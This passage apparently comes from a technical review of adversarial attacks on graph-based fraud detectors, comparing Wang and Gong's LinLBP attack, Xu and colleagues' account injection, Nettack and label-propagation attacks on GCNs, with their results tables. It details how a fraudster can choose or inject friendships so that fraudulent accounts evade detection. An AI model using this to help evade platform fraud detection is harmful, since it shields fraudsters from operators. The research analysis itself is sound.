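This 20% applies only to normal accounts. The attacker also knew every fraudulent account and all the edges between them. Since half of the nodes are fraudulent, he saw about 60% of the graph. Wang and Gong justify this by assuming that the fraudulent accounts all belong to one attacker. On a real platform, many unrelated fraudsters are active at once, and each knows only his own accounts. The result is good evidence that an attacker can succeed with a limited sample of normal accounts, but it doesn't show that he can succeed while seeing only a fifth of the network.

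A final test combined all three limitations. By default, the attacker guessed a weight of 0.05, used a substitute list of 400 accounts and saw 20% of the normal accounts. Varying each of these in turn affected the FNR much as it had in the separate tests.

Wang and Gong chose to attack LinLBP partly because its constant edge weight keeps the derivatives simple. They did not design attacks for random walk methods or JWP, where a new edge also changes other weights, but found that the edges computed for LinLBP also worked against those methods.

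### Adding accounts to attack LinLBP

*Attacking Graph-Based Classification without Changing Existing Connections* (Xu, Du and Zeng, 2020) adapts the attack on LinLBP to node injection. The attacker opens n new accounts and connects them to existing accounts and to one another, leaving the original edges unchanged. The attacker wants LinLBP to label both the new accounts and a target set of existing fraudulent accounts as normal.

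Each new account may have at most K neighbours. Of these, r are targets and most of the others are normal accounts. To avoid attracting attention, the attacker links no more than l new accounts to any existing account. This limit fixes a weakness in Wang and Gong's procedure, which lets many targets befriend the same account.

If S is the set of new accounts and T the set of targets, the attacker's problem is

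minimise Σ B_uv C_uv + nC_node + α Σ_{u∈S} p_u + β Σ_{u∈T} p_u

C_node is the cost of opening an account. Since the attacker fixes n in advance, this cost does not affect which edges he chooses. The constants α and β have the same role as λ in the original attack.

Xu and colleagues set α and β to 1,000 and w to 0.01. For a link between a new account u and an existing account v that is not a target, the derivative is then C_uv + 10p_v, as in Wang and Gong's attack. If v is a target, the derivative is

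C_uv + 10p_v + 10p_u

The extra term appears because the new account's score also affects the target. Suppose the new account has a score of −0.3 and the link has a cost of 1. If the target's score is +0.1, the derivative is −1 and the link is worthwhile. If the target's score is +0.3, the derivative is +1 and the link is not worthwhile. The targets that most need help are therefore the least worthwhile to link to, so the attacker has to reserve r places for targets.

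The calculation is simpler than in the original attack. In each round, the attacker removes all of a new account's edges and ranks the possible neighbours by their derivatives. The attacker then connects the account to the r highest-ranked targets and the K − r highest-ranked other accounts.

Xu and colleagues treat the new accounts as slightly suspicious from the start, giving them a prior score of +0.1 instead of 0, because an operator might notice many registrations in a short time. Labelled accounts have priors of ±0.4, so one link to a labelled normal account lowers a new account's score by only 0.004 in the first round. Making the score negative would take more than 25 such links, or fewer links to accounts whose own scores have fallen well below −0.4.

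The positive prior makes the attacker's task harder, but LinLBP would also label a real user who has just joined and has only a few friends as fraudulent, because that user would start with the same +0.1.

### Results of the injection attack

Xu and colleagues used Wang and Gong's versions of Enron and Facebook, with 100 randomly chosen targets, uniform costs between 1 and 10, and l = 20. They first varied r with K fixed at 40, and the best r was about half of K on Enron and 40% of K on Facebook. With fewer links to targets, the new accounts looked normal but had little influence on the targets. With r at 30 or more on Enron, or 21 or more on Facebook, the new accounts had too few normal friends to look normal, and no target evaded detection.

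On Enron, the attack hid all the new accounts and all the targets in some settings, such as 90 new accounts with 40 neighbours each, or 70 with 50 each. In the first case, each target gained about 18 neighbours on average, while the average node on Enron originally has 11. With K at 20 or 30, the attack failed.

On Facebook, at most about half of the targets evaded detection, because the targets had too many existing friendships for the new ones to outweigh. Wang and Gong's original attack hid 66% of random targets on Facebook under uniform costs, though the two experiments used different budgets and prior scores.

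Adding more new accounts did not always help the attacker. On Facebook with K at 30 or 70, the FNR for the targets fell as the attacker added accounts, reaching zero at about 130 new accounts. Each popular normal account could accept only 20 links, so later accounts had to link to less useful neighbours, which left their scores too high to help the targets.

An attacker cannot make two genuine users unfriend each other, so Xu and colleagues argue that injection is more practical than changing edges between existing accounts. But Wang and Gong's attack doesn't require genuine users to unfriend each other either, since every edge it changes has a target at one end.

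Lowering the targets' scores indirectly, through new accounts, is inefficient under LinLBP. Suppose a new account befriends 20 normal accounts with scores of −1. Its score becomes 0.1 − 20 × 0.01 = −0.1. If it then befriends 20 targets, it lowers each of their scores by 0.001, or 0.02 in total. If the targets had befriended those 20 normal accounts themselves, their scores would have fallen by 0.2 in total, ten times as much. This calculation covers only one step along each edge and ignores the targets' positive scores, which would make the new account even less effective. Injection therefore makes most sense when the fraudster also has another use for the new accounts, or when friend requests from the target accounts would attract attention.

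The attack requires particular people to accept friend requests, as injection attacks on GNNs do. With K = 40 and r = 20, each new account needs about 20 friends who are not targets. Xu and colleagues suggest that users who want to expand their networks will readily accept, but they did not test this.

They also tested an attacker who knew less about the classifier. With 50 new accounts, knowing 40% of the training labels was enough, but attacks with more accounts required more labels. Guessing the weight was riskier, since an attacker who picked a value at random between 0 and 0.1 had only about a 50% chance of an effective attack. The attack was much more sensitive to this guess than Wang and Gong found on Epinions, perhaps because many new accounts have scores close to zero, where a small error can change the label.

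Even so, an attacker on Enron who guessed a weight of 0.03 and knew 40% of the training labels could hide 80% of the targets by adding 50 accounts with 40 neighbours each. In all these tests, the attacker still knew the complete graph and which existing accounts were fraudulent.

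## Why an attack built for one classifier can lose force on another

An attacker who uses LinLBP to choose which friendships to form ranks possible friends by their posterior scores. If the operator runs a GCN instead, those friendships affect the target through a different formula, so his ranking may be wrong.

### One new friendship under each classifier

A new friend v adds about w times v's score to the target's LinLBP score. When a one-layer GCN computes the target's output, it weights v's features by 1/√((d_t + 1)(d_v + 1)), where d_t and d_v are the numbers of friends the target and v have once they are linked.

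Suppose a fraudulent account with four friends can befriend one of two normal accounts. One is a hub with 99 friends, and the other is a leaf with one friend. The weight w is 0.01.

| | Hub | Leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Friends after the new link | 100 | 2 |
| LinLBP score | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Change in the target's LinLBP score | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Weight of its features in a one-layer GCN | 1/√(6 × 101) ≈ 0.041 | 1/√(6 × 3) ≈ 0.236 |

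The hub is five times as useful as the leaf against LinLBP, but the leaf is the better choice against the GCN if both accounts look equally normal, because its features count 5.8 times as much as the hub's.

In the GCN, adding either new friend also lowers the weight of the target's own features from 1/5 to 1/6 and the weight of each old friend's features by about 9%. Even a new friend with neutral features therefore weakens the evidence of fraud. Under LinLBP, the old friends keep their full effect, and a new friend with a score of zero changes nothing.

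How much an attacker loses by befriending the wrong account can depend on which classifier the attack was planned for. Suppose the hub's features favour "normal" five times as strongly as the leaf's, in line with their LinLBP scores. An attacker who plans for LinLBP befriends the hub, which still has 86% of the leaf's effect on the GCN. An attacker who plans for the GCN befriends the leaf, which has only 20% of the hub's effect on LinLBP. If the two accounts' features are equally strong, the hub has only 17% of the leaf's effect on the GCN, so planning for the wrong classifier loses most of the effect in both cases.

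With a second layer, the target also receives the features of the new friend's friends. The calculation here leaves out ReLU and assumes that all these accounts look equally normal and have three friends each. The hub itself now has a weight of only 0.007, but its 99 other friends add 0.200, for a total of 0.207. The leaf has a weight of 0.118 and its one other friend adds 0.068, for a total of 0.186, so the hub is slightly better again. If the friends' friends have 24 friends each instead of three, the totals are 0.087 for the hub and 0.145 for the leaf, so the leaf is better.

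So a GCN does not always give a leaf more weight than a hub, and some GNNs never do. A GNN that takes an unweighted average over the target and its friends would give the hub and the leaf the same weight, 1/6, in its first layer.

### Adding evidence and averaging it

Hubs tend to be attractive to attackers under LinLBP because it adds each neighbor's contribution to an account's score in full. A normal account with many normal friends receives a small negative contribution from each of them.

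*Graph Belief Propagation Networks* (Jia, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in a classifier that belongs to both families. A small neural network turns each node's features into a prior, and belief propagation then spreads the priors along the edges using a learned coupling between labels. The classifier's confidence about a node can grow exponentially with its number of neighbours, which the paper contrasts with GNNs. If each neighbour multiplies the odds of "normal" by 1.5, four neighbours give odds of about 5 to 1 and 20 give more than 3,000 to 1. In a GCN, the combined weight of n similar neighbours grows only roughly as √n. The exponential growth interfered with training, so Jia and colleagues reduced the weight of high-degree nodes in the training loss.

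Some collective classifiers normalise instead of adding, so that choice does not separate the two families. The common random walk methods, for example, divide an account's score among its friends. An attack can also lose force between two collective classifiers that both add. *Semi-Supervised Node Classification on Graphs* (Wang et al.) multiplies each neighbour's scores by a learned matrix of how strongly each pair of labels is associated. If that matrix reflects a graph where fraudsters mostly link to normal users, a friendship with a normal user becomes evidence of fraud. Edges computed for LinLBP, which uses a constant positive weight, would then make the target look more like a fraudster.

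The hub and leaf example suggests a possible reason for weak transfer between LinLBP and GCN, but Wang and Gong did not test this explanation in their 2019 comparison. Researchers could test it directly by recording how many friends the chosen accounts have, then repeating each attack with candidates that have similar numbers of friends. If the difference in number of friends is the cause, transfer should improve.

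### Which edges attacks on GNNs choose

The evidence on edge choice partly fits the example. The peripheral nodes that GOttack favours usually have few neighbours, like the leaf, but they may be useful because they are far from the target rather than because they have few neighbours.

Attacks on both families mostly add edges. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient, Direct, and Restricted Black-Box Graph Evasion Attacks*, found that additions made up more than half of the changes their attack chose against two-layer GCNs, on all three citation graphs and at every budget. The LinLBP attack also mostly added edges on Facebook. A general preference for additions therefore can't explain weak transfer. If the edges differ, the difference must be in which nodes they connect to the target.

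Targets with few neighbours are also easier to attack in both families of classifier. With four changes per target on the GCN, Wang and colleagues succeeded against every target with at most four neighbours, but against at most 83% of the others. The reason is different under LinLBP, where the attacker must cancel a larger positive score for a target with 40 fraudulent friends than for one with four.

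The attacker's aim also affects where an attack makes its changes. Metattack, which poisons a GCN to lower its accuracy across the graph, tends to place its changes next to labelled training nodes, because those nodes determine the learned weights. The LinLBP attacker places every change at a target. Ma and colleagues ranked nodes for feature changes by random-walk importance, which favoured central nodes, because they aimed to affect many other nodes at once. The edges changed by an untargeted GCN attack would therefore differ greatly from those changed by the LinLBP attack, even if both classifiers weighted edges identically.

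Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that gradient-based searches end far from the best set of changes. If they are right, the edges an attack picks depend on its search method as well as on the classifier. The attack might often pick edges to low-degree neighbours because a gradient search finds them easily, and miss combinations that would work better.

### Planning a GNN attack with label propagation

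The opposing argument is that the two families are close enough for one to guide an attack on the other. Wang and colleagues make the most explicit version of it. They plan attacks on a GCN using label propagation, a collective method that has no trained weights and ignores features. In each round, a node v receives

y_v^(k) = Σ_u y_u^(k−1) / √(d_u d_v)

where y_u holds node u's scores for the possible labels, and the sum runs over v's neighbours and v itself. After K rounds, the influence of u on v is a sum over all K-step paths between them, each contributing the product of its edge weights. In a K-layer GCN without ReLU, exactly the same sum multiplies u's features on their way to v.

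This gives the paper's main theorem. Let the feature-label influence of u on v be the amount that u's features add to v's score for u's own label. Then

feature-label influence of u on v = C × label influence of u on v

where C depends on the GCN's weights and on u's features. The attacker does not know C, but he can calculate the label influence from the graph. To move the target to label c, he tries to maximise the total influence of nodes labelled c minus the total influence of nodes with the target's current label. He adds edges to nodes of the first group or deletes edges to nodes of the second, one change at a time.

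The derivation makes several assumptions. For a GCN with ReLU, it assumes that every path through the network is active with the same probability. It also assumes that only nodes labelled c contribute noticeably to the target's score for c. Wang and colleagues say their experiments support this second assumption, although the experiments measure the attack's success rather than these contributions.

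The attacker's objective omits C as a constant, but C contains u's features, so it can differ from node to node. Suppose two normal accounts each have a label influence of 0.1 on the target. If C is 5 for the one with a typical profile and 0.5 for the one with an odd profile, they add 0.5 and 0.05 to the target's score for "normal", yet the attacker ranks them as equal. The objective is therefore an approximation even for a GCN without ReLU, unless C is the same for all the nodes involved.

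The approximation still works well on citation graphs. For each graph, Wang and colleagues chose 100 targets that the GCN classified correctly, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the GCN's prediction to the target's second most probable label. The next table gives the success rates on Cora against a two-layer GCN.

| Attack | 2 changes | 4 changes | 6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
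| Label influence | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Nettack | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Queries for confidence scores only | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The paper also gives a second set of figures, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.95, for the label influence attack on Cora. These exactly match its results for a linear GCN on a graph of 169,343 papers, and the results also match at the two higher budgets, so one row is probably a copying error. Either way, the attack comes close to Nettack. It was also 5 to 50 times faster because it multiplies edge weights instead of feature and weight matrices.

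The attacker needs to know the part of the graph around the target and the labels of the nodes there. If he doesn't have the labels, he can query the GCN and use its predictions instead, which changed the success rate by less than two percentage points. In these tests he also needed to know which class the GCN ranked second for each target. With a fraud detector that has only two classes, that would be whichever class it didn't predict.

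An attack may weaken when it is planned on a model with a different number of layers from the target classifier. Against a four-layer GCN on Cora, an attack using label influence calculated for four layers succeeded on 93% of targets with four changes. Nettack, which uses a two-layer surrogate to choose its changes, succeeded on 80%. The mismatch in depth could plausibly explain the whole gap, though other differences between the two methods may contribute.

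Wang and colleagues also applied edges planned for a two-layer GCN to other GNNs. The table shows success rates with six changes per target and known labels. GAT is a GNN that learns how much attention to give each neighbour.

| Graph | GCN | GCN without ReLU | GAT | JK-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Citeseer | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Pubmed | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

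The attack remained effective on all the classifiers tested, but on Cora its success rate fell by about a third against GAT and JK-Net. Different edge weighting cannot be the only cause, because the GCN without ReLU weights edges the same way as the original, and the attack still failed more often against it. The success criterion may account for some of the drop. The attack targeted the label that the original GCN ranked second, and it counted as a failure if another classifier predicted a different wrong label.

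This does not show that edges planned using LinLBP would work on a GCN. The theorem connects the GCN to a form of label propagation that also divides by the square roots of both degrees, so it ranks the hub and the leaf in the same order as the GCN. LinLBP, which the theorem does not cover, adds scores without this division and can rank the two accounts in the opposite order.

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) connects GNNs to another model of spreading, the linear threshold model, in which a node switches state once the combined weight of its switched neighbours passes a threshold. The attacker looks for the few nodes that will cause the most switches. This gives black-box attacks on GNNs a simple interpretation, but the linear threshold model also differs from LinLBP.

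### Injection guided by label propagation

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to nodes the attacker adds in *Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network*. Their attack, LPGIA, aims to cause errors across the whole graph. The attacker trains a surrogate GCN and spreads its predictions along the edges by label propagation, again dividing by the square roots of both nodes' degrees.

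If an injected node u with d_u links connects to a victim i that had d_i neighbours, u's predicted probabilities enter the victim's with a weight of

α / √((d_i + 1) d_u)

where α, set to 0.9, determines how much a node takes from its neighbours. For a victim with three neighbours, an injected node has a weight of 0.45 if it has no other links, but only 0.225 if it has four links in total. The victim's old neighbours lose about 13% of their weight in both cases. Spreading an injected node over more victims thus weakens its effect on each. Under LinLBP, a new account with a fixed score affects each additional friend by the same amount.

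LPGIA gives every node a target label, which is the surrogate's second most probable class for that node. It groups the nodes by target label and scores each one as a potential victim. One part of the score measures how much the share of neighbours with the victim's current label would drop if the victim gained one neighbour with another label. If all d_i of its neighbours share its label, the drop is 1/(d_i + 1), so this part favours victims with few neighbours. The other part favours victims whose neighbours have the same target label, because an error may then spread. Each injected node connects to a cluster of victims from one group and receives features that the surrogate associates with their target label.

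Zhu and colleagues assume that neighbours tend to have the same label and that the GNN's learned link between features and labels stays fixed, as it does in evasion attacks. For errors to spread, neighbours should also share a target label. On four citation graphs, neighbours shared a target label 60% to 84% of the time, depending on the graph and the GNN.

With injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph, LPGIA lowered accuracy more than each of four other injection attacks did, for all five GNNs tested, on all four graphs. When the operator retrained on the altered graph, average accuracy was 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points higher than under evasion, depending on the graph. This is consistent with the assumption that the learned link between features and labels stays fixed.

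Tests that replace parts of the method show how much of the damage comes from the label propagation analysis. The table gives accuracy under evasion, in per cent, averaged over the five GNNs.

| Version of the attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.4 | 85.5 | 73.0 | 85.7 |
| Full LPGIA | 75.1 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 75.9 |
| Victims scored by low degree only | 76.2 | 73.1 | 68.0 | 77.0 |
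| Victims scored at random | 77.2 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 77.7 |
| Features copied from random real nodes | 80.8 | 82.7 | 71.9 | 84.0 |

Scoring victims by low degree alone did at least 84% as much damage as the full method, and slightly more on Cora-ML. Copying features from random nodes removed more than two thirds of the damage on every graph. The attack therefore depends mainly on the injected features. Even the weaker versions use label propagation, since they all keep the grouping by target label, but its more elaborate rule for scoring victims adds little to a preference for low-degree nodes.

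This makes LPGIA poorly suited to attacking LinLBP, which would ignore the injected features. With two classes, every victim whose target label is "normal" is currently labelled fraudulent. Suppose an injected account with no prior score is connected to four of these victims, each with a score of +0.3. With w = 0.01, the injected account's score becomes 0.012, which in turn adds 0.00012 to each victim's score. The victims then look slightly more fraudulent, when the attack is meant to make them look normal.

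Zhu and colleagues saw a similar problem in their method, where an injected node could take on its victims' current label and pass it back to them. They reduced the problem by choosing a better mix of victims, and in a GNN the injected node's malicious features also counteract it. An attacker facing LinLBP can use neither remedy when every victim has a positive score, so he has to connect the new accounts to normal users too, as Xu and colleagues did in their injection attack.

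## The direct comparison of 2019: Nettack against the LinLBP attack

Wang and Gong ran their own LinLBP attack and the edge-only version of Nettack on the same graph, for the same targets, and then applied six classifiers to the altered graphs. The graph had 8,078 nodes and consisted of the Facebook graph and a copy of it that served as the fraudulent half. The 100 targets were connected to one another, every edge change had the same cost, and each attacker could change 20 edges per target.

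### The head-to-head results

The figures are false negative rates (FNRs) on the 100 targets.

| Classifier | No attack | Nettack | LinLBP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| LINE | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Random walk | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| LBP | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| JWP | 0 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| LinLBP | 0 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Time to compute the attack | – | 9 hours | 10 seconds |

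Each attack had its highest FNR on the classifier it was designed for. On GCN, Nettack hid 64 targets and the LinLBP attack hid 54. On the four collective classifiers, the LinLBP attack hid 92 to 94 targets and Nettack hid 13 to 33.

The LinLBP attack transferred to GCN much better than Nettack transferred to LinLBP. On GCN, the LinLBP attack hid 84% as many targets as Nettack did, while on LinLBP, Nettack hid only 23% as many as the LinLBP attack did. The hub and leaf example has the same asymmetry, though its numbers were invented.

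A fraudster who doesn't know which classifier the operator uses would therefore do better to use the LinLBP attack. If he believes the classifier is either GCN or LinLBP, then on these figures Nettack hides more accounts on average only if he is at least 88% sure that it is GCN.

The gaps on the collective classifiers, 59 to 80 percentage points, are far too large to be due to chance. The 10-point gap on GCN is less certain, and Wang and Gong give no error bars. With two independent samples of 100 targets, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. But the two attacks had the same targets, which usually makes a comparison more precise. How much more depends on how many targets both attacks hid, which Wang and Gong do not report. The targets were also linked to one another, so their labels tend to change together, and 100 of them provide less evidence than 100 unrelated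 accounts.

The two attackers did not have equal access to the classifiers either. The LinLBP attacker knew the LinLBP classifier's parameters and training labels, while Nettack used a simplified surrogate to attack GCN. An attack that used the GCN's own gradients, such as PGD, might have hidden more than 64 targets.

### Which graph neural networks did the LinLBP attack win on?

Wang and Gong conclude that their attack does better than Nettack against collective classification and "some graph neural network methods". The only evidence for the second claim is the result on LINE, a node embedding method. GCN was the only method in the comparison that counts as a graph neural network today, and Nettack did better against it.

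The evidence is limited even for embedding methods. Wang and Gong left DeepWalk and node2vec out of the comparison because LINE missed the fewest targets when there was no attack. That is a reasonable way to choose, but LINE was also the embedding method most vulnerable to their own attack. With the same targets and costs, the LinLBP attack had an FNR of 0.85 on LINE, 0.71 on DeepWalk and 0.69 on node2vec. They do not report Nettack's results on DeepWalk or node2vec.

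Results from Zügner and colleagues suggest that Nettack would have done well on DeepWalk. When they relearned DeepWalk's vectors on graphs altered by Nettack, the share of targets classified correctly fell from 0.82 to 0.02 on Cora-ML, from 0.71 to 0.01 on Citeseer and from 0.63 to 0.06 on Polblogs. An effect near this size on Facebook would put Nettack ahead of the LinLBP attack's 0.71.

However, in its original tests, Nettack had a larger budget relative to the target's number of edges. Zügner and colleagues let the budget grow with that number, while the budget for every Facebook target was 20 changes, less than half the average of 44 friends. This probably also helps explain why Nettack failed on 36% of the Facebook targets with GCN, but on only 1% to 6% of the targets in those earlier tests.

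Choosing connected targets may also have favoured the LinLBP attack on LINE. With random targets, the attack's FNR on LINE was 0.61, just above Nettack's 0.58 with connected targets. Nettack might also have done worse with random targets, but Wang and Gong did not test this.

### A simple rule did better than Nettack on LinLBP

On LinLBP, Nettack reached an FNR of 0.22, about half the 0.43 that the Del-Add attack reached with the same graph, target selection and budget. Del-Add is a simple rule that uses no model of any classifier, so the LinLBP attack's 72-point lead over Nettack partly reflects how poorly Nettack suits LinLBP. The LinLBP attack's 51-point lead over Del-Add is a better measure of how much an attack gains from being designed for LinLBP.

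Nettack probably did poorly in part because the new friends it selects have low scores under LinLBP, as in the hub and leaf example. It may also have done poorly because it chooses changes for one target at a time. Suppose the best new friend for every target is the same normal account, which has one friend. If one target befriends it, the account's degree contributes a factor of 1/√3 to the weight of its features in GCN's first layer. If all 100 targets befriend it, the factor is 1/√102, which is 83% smaller.

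Under LinLBP, the shared friend could even become harmful. If its score is −0.10 and each target has a score of +0.3, the 100 new friendships add 100 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3 to its score in the next round. The friend's score becomes +0.2, so it makes the targets look more fraudulent.

Nettack could cause this problem if Wang and Gong computed each target's edges on the original graph and then combined them. If they ran it on the targets in turn, updating the graph each time, the shared friend would become less attractive after the first few links. They do not say which they did. The LinLBP attack largely avoids the problem because it recomputes the scores in every round with all the targets' changes included.

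Wang and Gong report Del-Add only for LinLBP, so it is unknown whether Nettack's 0.64 on GCN was better than that simple rule would have achieved. This is a serious gap because simple attacks can badly damage a GCN on a dense graph, as random edges between classes did on Polblogs.

### Applying the LinLBP attack's edges to other classifiers

Wang and Gong also tested how well the edges chosen for LinLBP worked against seven other classifiers on Facebook, Enron and Epinions. They tested transfer in this direction only, since they did not run Nettack on Enron or Epinions. Each cell below gives the FNR before and after the attack, with equal costs. GCN needed more memory on Epinions than their machine had.

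| Graph | Targets | JWP | LBP | Random walk | LINE | DeepWalk | node2vec | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Random | 0 → 0.76 | 0.07 → 0.70 | 0.13 → 0.68 | 0.07 → 0.61 | 0.25 → 0.55 | 0.20 → 0.50 | 0.12 → 0.52 |
| Facebook | Connected | 0 → 0.93 | 0.01 → 0.92 | 0.03 → 0.92 | 0.01 → 0.85 | 0.04 → 0.71 | 0.04 → 0.69 | 0.05 → 0.54 |
| Facebook | Close | 0 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.04 → 0.93 | 0.01 → 0.86 | 0.05 → 0.72 | 0.05 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.54 |
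| Enron | Random | 0 → 0.97 | 0.02 → 0.96 | 0.05 → 0.95 | 0.06 → 0.94 | 0.25 → 0.60 | 0.23 → 0.60 | 0.22 → 0.49 |
| Enron | Connected | 0 → 1.00 | 0 → 1.00 | 0.04 → 1.00 | 0.04 → 0.98 | 0.23 → 0.70 | 0.25 → 0.68 | 0.28 → 0.58 |
| Enron | Close | 0 → 1.00 | 0 → 1.00 | 0 → 0.98 | 0.13 → 1.00 | 0.30 → 1.00 | 0.30 → 0.95 | 0.30 → 0.65 |
| Epinions | Random | 0 → 0.96 | 0.07 → 0.96 | 0.08 → 0.95 | 0.33 → 0.96 | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.48 → 0.65 | not run |
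| Epinions | Connected | 0 → 0.96 | 0 → 0.95 | 0 → 0.94 | 0.31 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.75 | 0.42 → 0.75 | not run |
| Epinions | Close | 0 → 1.00 | 0 → 1.00 | 0 → 1.00 | 0.39 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.42 → 0.59 | not run |

The edges worked almost as well against other collective classifiers. In eight of the nine rows, the FNR on JWP, LBP and the random walk method was within 5 points of the FNR on LinLBP. The exception was Facebook with random targets, where the largest gap was 10 points. Learning the edge weights, as JWP does, gave the operator almost no protection.

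The random walk method divides a hub's score among its friends, yet the LinLBP attack still hid at least 92% of the connected targets from it on Facebook, Enron and Epinions. Dividing by the number of friends therefore cannot by itself explain why the attack transfers less well to GCN. A hub in a random walk method also collects score from many friends before dividing it, which may matter.

Wang and Gong suggest that GCN is more robust because it uses "higher order correlations" in the graph. This explanation is doubtful as stated, because a two-layer GCN only uses information from nodes within two steps, while LinLBP has no such limit. If using more distant nodes made a classifier robust to these edges, LinLBP should be more robust than GCN.

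The embedding methods vary too much to treat as one group. LINE was nearly as vulnerable as the collective classifiers on Enron and Epinions, and somewhat less so on Facebook. DeepWalk and node2vec were much less affected in most rows. But on Epinions, these two missed 42% to 50% of the targets even before the attack. Half of all nodes in the graph are fraudulent, so a detector that guessed at random would miss about 50%. The increases there may be small only because both methods were already close to random guessing.

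### Why the result on GCN is close to one half

The FNR on GCN stayed between 0.49 and 0.65 in all six equal-cost tests. One would expect an FNR near 0.5 if the attack removed the evidence that the targets were fraudulent without making them look clearly normal. Missing half of the fraudulent accounts is still a serious failure for an operator. On the collective classifiers, FNRs above 0.9 mean that the new edges caused nearly all the targets to be classified as normal.

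Another possible explanation is the number of friends each target has. The average fraudulent account on Facebook starts with about 44 fraudulent friends and 2.5 normal ones. In the test with connected targets, the LinLBP attacker added about 17 links and deleted about two per target. If every added link went to a normal account, an average target would end up with about 20 normal friends out of 62, or 32%. A classifier that averages over neighbours could easily still label this target as fraudulent, but LinLBP can label it as normal if the new friends have strong enough scores.

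Many accounts have fewer friends than the average. Xu and colleagues found that most accounts in the same graph have fewer than 50 friends and some have more than 1,000. For a target with ten friends, 20 new normal friends would make up two thirds of its neighbourhood. The attack on GCN may therefore succeed mainly on targets with few friends, whichever normal accounts they befriend. This is only a guess, because Wang and Gong do not break down their results by degree.

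Their tests with uniform costs fit this guess. For connected targets on Facebook, the attacker chose very different edges under uniform and equal costs, yet the FNR on GCN was nearly the same (0.53 and 0.54). Across all three ways of selecting targets on Facebook and Enron, switching from equal to uniform costs never changed the FNR on GCN by more than 0.01.

This stability makes the LinLBP attack's 0.54 on GCN more trustworthy than a result from a single test. But Wang and Gong report only one result for Nettack on GCN, so readers can't tell whether its 0.64 is equally stable.

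Results on the embedding methods were much less stable. On Epinions with random targets, the FNR on DeepWalk was 0.65 under equal costs and 0.85 under uniform costs, although uniform costs made the attack slightly less effective on LinLBP. With close targets on the same graph, the same change in costs lowered the FNR on LINE from 0.96 to 0.69. Two sets of edges that are almost equally effective against LinLBP can therefore differ in FNR by 20 points or more on another method. Nettack's 27-point deficit on LINE in the head-to-head test is no larger than the second difference, so a single test is weak evidence for a general ranking.

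### Transfer when some edges cost more

The next table gives the FNR after the attack under graded costs, which are high for links to uncompromised normal accounts. The FNR was lower than under equal costs in most tests.

| Graph | Targets | JWP | LBP | Random walk | LINE | DeepWalk | node2vec | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Random | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
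| Facebook | Connected | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Facebook | Close | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Enron | Random | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Enron | Connected | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Enron | Close | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Epinions | Random | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.65 | not run |
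| Epinions | Connected | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.70 | not run |
| Epinions | Close | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.49 | not run |

On Facebook, the gap between LinLBP and GCN narrowed from 40 points to 23 for connected targets and from 26 to 19 for random ones. The comparison with Nettack used only equal costs because Nettack cannot account for other costs. The 40-point gap therefore applies only to an attacker who can befriend all normal accounts equally easily.

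The FNR fell most for embedding methods on Enron. With close targets, the FNR on DeepWalk fell from 1.00 to 0.48. With connected targets, the FNR on LINE fell from 0.98 to 0.63, while the FNR on LinLBP fell only from 1.00 to 0.92. The attacker had 100 compromised accounts and added 1,497 edges. Judging by the total cost, most of these edges must have led to the compromised accounts, so each account gained about 15 fraudulent neighbors on a graph where the average node has 11 neighbors. LINE learns an account's vector from its links, so it may have placed the compromised accounts near the fraudsters, which would make those accounts less useful as normal neighbors.

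Wang and Gong state that their attack had its lowest FNRs on GCN. But across the three cost models on Facebook and Enron, GCN alone had the lowest FNR in 14 of 18 tests and tied for the lowest in one. DeepWalk or node2vec had a lower FNR in the other three. The increase over the no-attack rate is often a better measure, since GCN missed 22% to 30% of the targets on Enron without an attack.

### Did the operator retrain the GCN?

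For these tests, Wang and Gong altered the graph and then applied each classifier to it. They don't say whether the GCN kept the weights it had learned on the original graph, so the test on GCN may have measured either evasion or poisoning. They almost certainly retrained LINE, and the question does not arise for LinLBP.

Retraining would have been fair to Nettack, because Zügner and colleagues, in a talk about the method, define its aim as lowering accuracy after training or retraining on the altered data. They also describe poisoning as generally harder than evasion, so both attacks might have hidden more targets from a GCN with fixed weights. The gains may not have been equal, and a gap of 10 targets is small enough that the difference could change which attack hid more.

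### What the GCN could learn from

The copied graph has no separate profiles for fraudulent and normal users, and Wang and Gong do not say which node features they gave the GCN. A common choice for a graph without features is the identity matrix, which gives each node a unique feature. The first layer then has separate weights for each account. Apart from regularisation, training adjusts those weights only if the account is within two steps of a labelled one.

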